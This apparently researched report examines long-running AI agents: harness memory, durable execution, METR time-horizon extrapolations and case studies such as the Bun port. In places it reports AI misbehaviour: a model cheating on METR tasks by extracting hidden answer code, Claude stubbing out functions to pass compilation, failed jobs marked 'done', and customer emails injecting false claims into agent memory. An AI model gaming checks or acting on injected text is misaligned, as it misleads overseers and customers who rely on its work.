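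Vendors can argue that customers already want agents that pursue longer objectives and that products are only now catching up. The share of HubSpot's Pro+ customers using agents doubled in nine months, and Claude Code's users give it more freedom as they gain experience. Few businesses have given an agent a goal for the quarter, but most haven't had the chance, since Salesforce's Hunter was still in a pilot in October. Usage records from early 2026 would therefore show little demand for such products even if customers wanted them.

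Sceptics can reply that customers can already buy autonomy in small amounts and have mostly used it for small jobs. Customers pay by the ticket or the lead, want to know the bill in advance and keep a person involved in most of what agents do. Agent use could grow for years on these terms, with agents resolving many millions more tickets but taking on hardly any more objectives that last weeks or months.

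The sceptics describe what customers buy today more accurately, but there is much less evidence about what customers would buy if agents could work reliably for a quarter. People's growing trust in Claude Code is the best sign for vendors, but programmers developed that trust through work they could check the same day and usually undo. A sales manager who waits thirteen weeks for each result can judge an agent's work only four times a year, and may lose a few customers during each wait.

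Vendors could settle much of this from their own logs. For each objective a customer sets, they could publish how long it stayed active, how many times the agent ran, how often a person stepped in, which actions needed approval and how it ended. Duration alone would mislead, because an objective can stay active only because nobody remembered to switch the agent off. Vendors would also need to report how often the agent changed its plan in response to events, to distinguish pursuing a goal from repeating a task, and how many customers renewed at full price after seeing the results. If most of Hunter's customers set goals of a month or more, relaxed their approval rules over time and then renewed, that would be strong evidence for the vendors. The sceptics would be right about both the market and the product if most objectives were routine tasks, such as producing a weekly report.

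## How products keep an objective alive between sessions

Salesforce sells Hunter as an agent that can hold a goal for weeks. Like other current products, it is more accurately described as a database that stores the goal and a program that repeatedly supplies it to a model, since the model itself retains nothing between runs.

A stored goal can survive crashes and model upgrades, but colleagues can edit it, software can drop it from a summary, and the agent can misread it in a later run. Better models will prevent only some of these errors.

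### The cycle of sleep and work

The sales agent with forty stalled deals follows the cycle described in Anthropic's November guide to always-on agents. An event starts a session, the model works through its usual loop of actions, and the agent saves a record of what happened before going idle again.

Baeke (2026), in *Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day*, describes the personal assistants he built on this pattern. They run for a few minutes a day, using a Microsoft service that saves a snapshot of the disk when the computer stops and restores it when the computer starts again. He decided against keeping a computer running for each assistant because it would spend 99% of its time waiting. He also decided against using a blank computer for each request because the assistant would lose anything half finished, such as a spreadsheet.

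Anthropic builds the cycle from five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

With an event inbox, each source adds its events to a durable list, usually a database table, and a background program picks them up from there. The list shows which events the agent has dealt with, and the software can discard duplicates. This prevents two problems that arise when every source calls the agent directly. If a customer's reply and a manager's approval arrive together, they can start two competing runs, and both might email the customer. A crash can also lose an event.

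Timers start a run when nothing has happened. A sales agent needs them because a buyer's silence is often the most important news about a deal, and no message arrives to start a run. A timer can supply most of an agent's persistence. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a small computer that wakes five times a day and starts a new Claude Code session on eight of his software projects. The agent fixes failing tests and builds features he requested the night before, and he reviews and merges the results. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) dates Anthropic's scheduling feature to 9 June. Developers have to store schedules so that they survive a restart. On Cloudflare's platform, saved schedules do, but a timer held only in a program's working memory is lost, so an agent relying on one to check a deal in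 three weeks might never run the check.

Memory carries information from one run to the next. The main difficulty, according to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), is that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what will happen next. Anthropic's partial remedy is a process it calls dreaming, which reorganises the agent's memory and corrects mistakes in it.

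MongoDB, a database company, separates an agent's memory from the state of a single run, which includes the current plan and the agent's position in it. It blames many failures on teams that manage the two as one, for example by giving them the same expiry date. A sales agent can safely forget how far it got with an earlier draft, but it has to remember a promise to a customer until the customer signs or leaves.

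Permissions limit what the agent may do. Salesforce announced new controls on 3 December, and *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may read account details and draft an email but not send it. According to *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026), Meta's Muse has a second agent, Sentinel, on the same machine, and nothing reaches the internet without approval through Sentinel. Permissions can also change the agent's job while the stored objective stays the same. If an administrator stops the sales agent from sending email in week five, the agent can no longer do much to achieve its goal.

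The outbox controls how the agent's work reaches people. In ordinary business software, an outbox is a list of messages that one program queues and another sends and marks as sent. Because queuing and sending are separate steps, a person or a rule can still stop a message before it reaches the customer.

Salesforce's runtime for Hunter does some of the same things. Rijo lists three capabilities: memory, which carries context and progress between sessions; durable execution, which keeps the plan going and lets the agent resume or change course; and dynamic steering, which adjusts the agent's behaviour to an individual user's feedback. Customers can also use a Salesforce language called Agent Script to set rules for certain decisions instead of leaving them to the model. Dynamic steering makes a salesperson's passing remarks part of the agent's instructions, so the agent has to work out how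 widely each remark applies. If she tells Hunter to be less pushy with one customer, for example, it has to decide whether she meant her other customers as well.

### Durable execution

Over three months, some computer restarts and network failures will interrupt an agent's run. Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026) explains that with a simple coding agent such as Pi, a person looks at what happened and tells the agent to continue. An always-on agent may have nobody watching it, so it needs a way to recover automatically.

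Products usually keep an objective alive between sessions through durable execution. In *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, Prakash describes a runtime that saves the result of every step involving an outside system. Suppose a run has three steps: the agent asks the model what discount to offer, emails the offer, and updates the customer record. If the server fails after the email, a new server runs the program again from the beginning, but it uses the saved results of the first two steps and performs only the third. Saving the model's answer matters because the model might choose a different discount if asked again. The email could then offer 10% while the customer record shows 15%.

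Abdelrahman (2026) objects in *Durable execution without history replay* that this method makes the whole history part of every recovery, which becomes a burden for agents that run for days and call many tools. He built an alternative that saves the program's current position and restores it directly. He is promoting his own system, but the objection is reasonable. Both methods return the agent to where it was.

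Recording each step doesn't prevent every repeated action. If the server fails after the email is sent but before the runtime records it, the restarted program finds no record of the email and sends another. *Agentic AI Needs Durable Execution, Not Just Smarter Prompts* (2026) lists repeated emails, support tickets and payments among the common results. The standard precaution is to give each action a unique number so that the receiving system can ignore a repeat. This works well for payments, but ordinary email has no such check.

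### What a complete record can't fix

Prakash warns that "durable is not the same as correct" and names five problems that remain. The sales agent could run into all of them.

An agent may never see the outcome of its actions. For example, its record may correctly show that it sent an email, but not that the email went to a spam folder. In *The Infrastructure Behind Agents That Run for Months* (Bronsdon, 2026), Tony Holdstock-Brown, who runs a company that sells durable execution, suggests tracking events that show how each run turned out. He argues that this can cover every run, whereas having a model judge the agent's whole transcript is expensive. For a stalled deal, though, the relevant event is a signature, which may come two months after the email.

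Circumstances can also change while the agent waits. A manager approves a discount on Monday, the finance department freezes all discounts on Wednesday, and the agent resumes on Thursday with the approval still in its records. The runtime recovers by reusing saved answers, so it can't treat one as unreliable just because it is old. The agent has to check again before it acts, and someone has to decide which facts need checking.

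Developers will almost certainly change the code during a thirteen-week job. Replaying a record works only if the program runs the same steps in the same order. If a new version checks a customer's credit before making an offer, the old version's record has no result for that check, and recovery may fail. Changes in outside tools can be harder to notice, because the agent may keep working but perform worse.

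An agent can store more information than fits in the model's context window. When a session gets too long, the harness usually replaces older messages with a summary, a step developers call compaction. A promise made in week two may therefore still be stored in week ten but be missing from the model's context.

Finally, text from outside the company can steer the agent. A customer's email might say "Your manager has agreed to 40% off". In a single chat, that claim could spoil one answer, but an always-on agent might copy it into its notes and then read it on every later run alongside the company's own information.

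### One objective over a quarter

The table follows the instruction to rescue the forty deals through a hypothetical quarter.

| When | Where the objective is | Who or what can change it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The manager's message | The manager | The message sets no limit on discounts |
| Day 1, after planning | A measurable goal and a plan in storage | The manager, the agent and administrators | "Rescue" becomes "signed by quarter end", which heavy discounts can achieve |
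| Week 2 | Notes on each deal | Every run of the agent | A run leaves out a promise to a customer |
| Week 5 | Customer records | Sales staff and other agents | A colleague takes over an account, but the plan still includes it |
| Week 6 | The summary of a long session | The software that compresses it | An old approval looks like a new one |
| Week 8 | A timer and a watch for a customer's reply | Developers and administrators | The reply arrives but no run starts |
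| Week 13 | An expiry date | The manager | The quarter ends and the agent keeps emailing |

The first distortion can happen within minutes, when the agent turns a loose instruction into a measurable goal. A human salesperson does this too, but she knows a good deal about her manager that isn't in the instruction. It would be sensible for the manager to read the agent's goal before it starts, since every later run will work from it.

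Another risk is that the notes lose facts as the agent rewrites them. Suppose the agent rewrites them from scratch in each of the 180 runs and keeps any particular fact 99% of the time. The chance that a fact from the first run reaches the last is 0.99¹⁷⁹, or about 17%. If the agent keeps it 99.9% of the time, the chance is still only 84%. Products don't have to work this way. A well-designed one would keep the objective and any promises in fields that the agent can read but not rewrite, which makes the objective fairly safe. The reasons behind earlier decisions are more likely to be lost, because they tend to exist only in the notes.

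Shared storage lets more agents use the same information. Salesforce's new Agent Memory lets one agent use what another has learned. In Dotson's example, a customer tells a sales agent that her company plans to expand into Europe, and a marketing agent can then use that information. If the sales agent misunderstood her, the marketing agent can repeat the mistake.

Withdrawing an objective can also be hard. If the manager writes "leave these customers alone now" in a chat, the agent may save the remark in its notes while the timer keeps starting runs. The withdrawal then works only if the model finds and obeys the remark in every new run, so cancelling the timer is more reliable.

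### Measured failures

Developers' blogs are full of such warnings, but measurements are scarce. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports one, from five runs in which an OpenAI coding agent chose a research question, carried out the study and wrote a paper. The agent had 12 hours of working time for its first draft. Whenever it reached a usage limit and stopped, a second agent later sent it a standard message to resume, and the pause did not count toward the 12 hours.

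In three of the five runs, the agent lost track of these messages once the software had compressed its conversation. It treated an old message as if it had just arrived and allowed itself extra time, at most 260 seconds. In one run, it noticed the error and withdrew the extra entry.

An extra 260 seconds is 0.6% of the 12 hours, and every run still met the real deadline. But an agent that made the same mistake with the message "yes, offer them the discount" might offer the discount twice. Each run also took less than a day, including the stops, which is short compared with what vendors promise. Fujimura could correct the times because the second agent kept separate records in its own workspace. A company that relied on the working agent's log would have had the wrong deadline and no reason to doubt it.

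Hunt and colleagues at the software company Corvic AI tested notes directly. Their Agent Board is a shared table on which an agent writes what it is waiting for and what it will do next, and stops. In a simulation, an agent moved 10, 50 or 200 database tables, wrote a note and stopped partway through the job. When it resumed, it had to give the job's identifier, the number of tables already moved, the next table and a setting it had discovered along the way. The researchers ran each case 20 times.

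| What the agent had when it resumed | Successes after 10 tables | After 50 tables | After 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its full history | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| A note in its own words | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| A note written to a checklist | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A vague note | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After 200 tables, 17 of the 19 failures of the agent's own notes happened because the agent had recorded everything except the number of tables already moved. That number could be worked out easily, but only from the history.

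The checklist succeeded every time, but it listed exactly the four facts that the agent would later need. In week two, a sales manager can list obvious items such as promises, prices and dates, but not every detail that will matter in week ten, so the result for notes in the agent's own words is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. But that result comes from one small model and an artificial task, and a stronger model might write much better notes.

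Notes also save fewer tokens than they seem to. After 200 tables, the agent needed 639 tokens to resume from the checklist note and 8,308 to resume from its history. But writing the note also took tokens, so the whole job used more with the note (10,978) than with the history (9,401). The note would save tokens overall only if the agent resumed several times, as a sales agent would.

A second simulation tested whether agents wake up when they should. On the Agent Board, another model, called the Board Keeper, reads each event and wakes the waiting agent it concerns. It never woke the wrong agent, but it missed 9 of 250 events, or 3.6%. At that rate, a sales agent waiting for 20 events in a quarter would have a 52% chance of missing at least one. A timer is a simple safeguard, because an agent that also wakes twice a day will find a missed event within hours.

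An agent can wait for a long job to finish without using many tokens. Hunt and colleagues report that an agent that checked on a job every 15 minutes for 24 hours, rereading its whole history each time, used an average of 152,025 tokens. Their own design, the Agent Board, used about 920, whether the job took ten minutes or a day. A plain script that called the agent when the job ended used about 205.

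Their most worrying finding comes from 16 jobs that one agent delegated to others in real use, mostly compiling documents. Three ended in errors, but the board recorded all three as "done" because the system marks a job as done when the worker stops, whatever the reason. Sixteen jobs are too few to give a failure rate. But for a standing objective, this kind of error is worse than a crash. After a crash, somebody may notice the unfinished work, but a deal wrongly marked "done" may never trigger another run and would appear as a success in the vendor's log.

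### How much the model contributes

In week six, the sales manager's company could replace one developer's model with another's without losing the objective, because it is stored outside the model. Similarly, Vercel's *Making every harness durable* presents a single layer of code that lets sessions of four different coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, survive crashes. Osmani also calls running for hours or days "mostly a harness story".

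The harness stores the text, but the model decides what to write down, whether an approval is out of date and when the plan no longer makes sense. Hunt and his colleagues compared the Board Keeper with a keyword-matching program, which missed 132 of the 250 events because people and systems had described the same job in different words. Better judgement by the model makes an objective more likely to still be useful after a quarter.

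The division of labour between the model and its harness will probably keep changing. Anthropic points out that harnesses are built on assumptions about what a model can't do alone, and these go out of date as models improve. In a year, an agent may no longer need a checklist for its notes, though it will still need something to start each session. Public accounts of these products describe how companies deploy models on objectives lasting weeks, but they do not establish whether any developer also trains its models on outcomes that far away.

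## What measured task length says about work lasting weeks

A harness can store an objective for a quarter, but the model still has to do good work each time the harness runs it. The best-known measure of how much work a model can do is METR's time horizon, which rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. At its current rate of growth, it would pass a working month in 2027 and a working year in 2028. The measurements are good evidence of rapid progress on checkable software tasks. Using them to predict weeks of unsupervised work requires several assumptions, some of them weak.

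### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task. These people are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and somebody who already knew it would probably be faster. If METR has no successful attempt to time, it estimates the length.

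The agent then tries each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve that METR (2026) describes can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and it also fixes the 80% horizon:

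80% horizon = *h* / 4^(1/*β*)

If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If *β* is 0.5, it is only a sixteenth.

An agent with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and never on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than the earlier calculation suggested. That calculation gave a 97% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. If that chance applies only to the mixed third, five attempts would produce at least one success on about 66% of all the tasks.

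METR does not report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The 80% horizon is also less solid than it looks. In a January note, METR (2026) warned that it does not measure this horizon separately but derives it from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve can flatten and lower the model's 80% horizon.

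### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR was running short of tasks that models could not complete. In January, it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. By May, METR was warning that the collection could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

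*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's results on a new set of harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half working days, though *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the result as a full working week. Faisal also reports that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

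Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, had already put growth at tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet. A cruder calculation, from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later, gives a somewhat longer doubling time of 4.2 months. But the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks, so the difference may mean little.

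### The judgement tests

METR also tested models on work that no program can grade. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, a task close to METR's own daily work, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The task requires finding an ability worth measuring and a way to measure it that a clever model can't cheat. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful.

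Newer models did better, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently meet this standard and still not be worth using.

In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In September, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, probably the same material. Such a test treats the raters' judgments as correct, so a model may lose marks for disagreeing with them on a question that philosophers haven't settled. The September evaluation also included a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, which is scored by training time. On coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested.

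The judgement tests are too few to support a forecast. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is real progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from it, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Kapoor, who doubts that adoption will be fast, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

These tests also capture only part of what makes long objectives difficult. METR's staff can score a design as soon as they have read it, although they would have to use it to learn how good it was. The sales agent's manager may have to wait a quarter to learn how well the agent did.

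### From 27 hours to a working year

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the time it takes to grow from 27 hours to *T* hours is

months = 3.6 × log₂(*T* / 27)

The table counts from METR's update of 20 November 2026 and compares this pace with the older one.

| Task length for a human | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 2 months: January 2027 | 4 months: March 2027 |
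| 167 hours (a working month) | 9.5 months: September 2027 | 18 months: June 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 22 months: October 2028 | 43 months: July 2030 |

At the faster pace, the horizon would be about 590 hours, or three and a half working months, in March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher.

The calculation assumes that the pace stays constant, that METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are about right, that longer tasks resemble the ones METR has measured, and that a 50% success rate is good enough. The first assumption is hard to check from METR's data. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable models of progress to the January version of the data. All four fit past progress equally well but gave very different forecasts.

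A single measurement can change a forecast a great deal. In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a 24-hour horizon. Then METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, describes her January forecast as much too conservative. In it, she guessed that agents would exceed 100 hours by December on tasks like METR's, though she pointed out that the Opus 4.6 measurement had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is much nearer to her first forecast. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so this isn't a fair test of either forecast.

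### Success rates above 50%

To estimate how long a task could be at the higher success rates that many businesses need, one has to know how success falls with length. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, measured in human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every hour. The 50% horizon is then a half-life:

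*p* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

An agent with a 27-hour half-life would succeed at 80% of 8.7-hour tasks and 99% of 23-minute tasks. It would have a 1.4% chance of completing a 167-hour task.

In this model, an agent needs a 50% horizon of 519 hours to complete a task that takes a working month 80% of the time. At the current pace, agents would reach that horizon in 15 months, not 9.5. A 99% success rate requires a horizon of about 11,500 hours, which they would reach in mid-2029.

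METR's measurements don't fit Ord's model well. In February 2026, METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours for 50% success and just over one hour for 80%. Ord's model assumes a constant failure rate, which would have made the 80% horizon 4.7 hours. The measured curve is therefore much flatter than the model predicts, with more failures on short tasks and, if the curve holds, more successes on very long ones. The next table applies both curves to an AI model with a 27-hour horizon. The right-hand column uses METR's formula with the slope implied by Opus 4.6's two February figures (*β* = 0.53).

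| | Constant failure rate | Curve as flat as Opus 4.6's |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 8.7 hours | 2 hours |
| Longest task at 95% success | 2 hours | 6 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% success | 23 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Chance of success on a 40-hour task | 36% | 45% |
| Chance of success on a 167-hour task | 1.4% | 28% |

The flatter curve is worse for a business that needs reliable work but better for a laboratory that can discard failed attempts. A researcher who gives an agent ten month-long problems would expect it to solve nearly three under the flatter curve and probably none under the steeper one.

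One likely reason for the flatness is that tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty for a model. Even if an agent has a constant failure rate on each kind of task, the hard kinds lower its overall success rate on short tasks and the easy kinds raise it on long ones. GPT-5's split between tasks it always completed and tasks it never completed fits this explanation.

Some of the flatness may come from the fitting method. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves slightly too shallow, which cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 12 hours. METR's formula also leaves little room for strong models to fail very easy tasks. They occasionally do, and a few such failures can flatten the whole curve. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as passes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over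 two hours. That is much closer to the 2.9 hours that a constant failure rate would give with a nine-hour 50% horizon.

METR also tried a more general survival model that includes Ord's as a special case. It predicted success on unseen families of tasks about as well as the standard curve did, so the data don't show which curve is right. Depending on the curve, an agent with a 27-hour horizon might have a 1.4% or a 28% chance of finishing a month-long task.

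Newer models have made even the 50% horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Builders say agents can deal with accumulating errors by testing and repairing their own work, but that works only if the agents don't cheat on the tests.

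### Disputed human times

METR's March analysis supports critics' long-standing complaint that its human times are too rough. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own estimates fall within a factor of four. Better numbers would be expensive, because having two people attempt each of fifty 167-hour tasks would take 16,700 hours of skilled work, or more than eight working years.

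ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results on 29 November with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be 12 or 62 hours.

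Such an error, a factor of 2.3, is 1.2 doublings, so it moves every extrapolated date in the first table by only a little over four months. It matters much more to a company deciding what to delegate today.

The known errors also partly cancel out. METR thinks its time estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high. One method suggests that correcting them would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler finds that counting the failures would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, that bias could still change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

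Another problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in the October paper *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly any more difficult for the models than tasks taking two. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since early 2025, because the leading models have been above 30 minutes since then.

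Others think METR's method understates progress. People fail at long tasks too, so a fixed 50% target becomes more demanding, relative to a human, as tasks get longer. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues on these grounds that horizons at fixed success rates are a poor guide to when models will match human programmers. The argument is sound in principle, but it needs good data on how often people fail, which METR has least of.

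### Tidy tasks and real work

METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while most jobs involve other people, unwritten background and results that are hard to score. It found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

METR replies that it has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting points. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes the popular inference from the graph that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Its author later responded to METR in a comment on Transformer, arguing that the benchmarks in other fields also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that the laboratories train their models hard for all of these benchmarks. If so, agreement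 between the benchmarks is weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch AI, a research group that found faster progress on three measures, cautions that these measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to verify.

The best evidence on real work comes from the AI labs. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

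OpenAI's published success rates support Naam's figure for the company. The October rates were 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to these rates, using the middle of each range as the task length, gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, which is about a twelfth of 27 hours.

But Naam's ratio of 33 probably exaggerates the gap at 80%. He compared OpenAI's figure with an 80% horizon he had estimated from the same model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not one METR had measured. His ratio implies an estimate of about nine hours. If newer models have curves as flat as Opus 4.6's, even a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of only two hours, and the gap would be about sevenfold.

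Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees assign are impossible. This could matter a great deal at high success rates. If one task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, however short the tasks were. The 50% figures are therefore a safer comparison, though impossible tasks lower those as well.

If the horizon on OpenAI's internal work also doubled every 3.6 months, the twelvefold gap would put it about a year behind the horizon on METR's tasks. It would grow from 2.2 hours in October 2026 to 167 hours in about September 2028. Naam doubts that it will grow that fast. He finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continues, the dates in the first table will be much too early for real work.

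METR's separate finding that research at Anthropic has sped up does not depend on time horizons.

### A year of work in seventeen days

Even a correct extrapolation would not show that an agent can pursue an objective for weeks. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a 167-hour task in about 33 hours. At that speed, the model that the trend predicts for October 2028 could finish a 2,000-hour task, about a year of one person's work, in 400 hours, or less than 17 days without a break. METR's test also would not require it to remember a promise for three months or notice that a manager had changed her mind.

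Agents may also not need a long time horizon for some long projects. Cotra points out that nobody would divide a one-hour debugging job among several people because its steps depend so closely on each other, whereas a team can easily split up a month-long software project and may work better that way. Very few tasks seem to her truly a year long, though a mathematician's work on one hard conjecture might be. If all large projects split up neatly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

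She doubts that this will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing six months of work into parts they could do without that understanding might itself take two months. She also notes that agents have already built some very precisely specified programs that would take a person weeks or months, which is longer than the agents' measured horizons would suggest they could handle. The sales agent's quarter of work may also be hard to divide. A model with a longer horizon would probably be better at deciding how to divide the work, but METR's tasks don't measure that skill directly.

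### A test of calendar span

To measure the effect of calendar span, a researcher would have to keep the work the same and change only the time it is spread over. For example, an agent might renegotiate forty supply contracts, a job that takes about 30 hours of run time. In one version, replies and approvals arrive within minutes, and the agent finishes in two days. In the other, the same messages arrive over thirteen weeks, and the agent starts each run with only its stored notes. If the agent secured good terms in the short version and poor ones in the long version, the span would be the cause.

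The long version should also include the ordinary events of a quarter. The finance department might freeze discounts in week three, a supplier might go bankrupt in week six, and the manager might withdraw part of the objective in week nine. Researchers would record every human intervention and whether the agent noticed each change, kept its earlier promises and stopped when told to. Giving some agents their full history at each run would help separate failures of memory from failures of judgement. Human staff should do the same job on the same schedule for comparison, since people also forget things.

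Much of this could be done quickly. A model keeps nothing between runs, so it would process a simulated quarter the same way as a real one with the same messages and dates, and the simulation could be finished in days. But the researchers would have to invent the suppliers' reactions, and they might well leave out whatever causes trouble in practice. Only a real quarter would include actual suppliers, software updates and colleagues who edit the records without telling anyone.

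A real test would need about 100 runs of each version to estimate a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. The runs could happen in parallel, but the test would still take thirteen weeks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models' horizons would be about 1.8 times as long at the end of the test as at the start, so the results would apply to a model that many customers had already replaced.

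## Agents left running for days or months on real work

Until somebody runs such a test, the best evidence comes from published accounts of agents left to do real jobs. Some of these jobs, such as translating a large program into another programming language, had a definite end and tests to check the result. Others, such as running a shop, could go on indefinitely. Announcements usually include the number of agents and how long they ran, but less detail about how much people helped.

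### Porting Bun in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents ported 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026. Porting means translating code into another language without changing what the program does. Bun is a tool for running and testing JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to port it because Zig allowed memory errors that caused crashes, whereas Rust rejects many such errors before the program can run. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5.

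Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a translation guide and tried it on three of Bun's 1,448 files. He then set up loops in which one copy of Claude translated a file, two more looked for faults in the new code without seeing the translator's reasoning, and a fourth made corrections. As many as 64 copies worked at once. None of the code ran when the translation was finished, so the copies worked through about 16,000 Rust compiler errors and then Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Within two days of the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

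Sumner watched for most of the eleven days. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions for the whole loop instead of repairing the code by hand. For instance, about two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began to interfere with each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. A stricter rule for the reviewers ended this within hours.

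One such correction could improve hundreds of files, so a single engineer could supervise 64 agents. He was still needed, because without the stricter rule the agents could have made the program compile by emptying out parts of it. The later tests would probably have exposed most of the damage, though.

The tests also missed some mistakes. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked until the port broke them, and his team has fixed them all. One came from a temporary number in the new code. A comment marked it for replacement in a later phase, but it was never replaced. This cut the number of filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. A sales agent could fail a customer in the same way, by recording a promise that no later run acts on.

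Users have also tested the port. Sumner reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since its 17 June release, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of the program.

The models cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same work, though he would never have started it if it had required that. His figure leaves out his own time and the eleven rounds of security review that followed. Roughly 92% of the tokens were cheap rereads from the cache, which fits the earlier calculation that rereading dominates long sessions.

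Each copy of Claude worked on a small part of the port, such as one file or a batch of errors, while Sumner and his loops kept track of the whole, so no single agent pursued the port for all eleven days.

### GitHub's fourteen weeks

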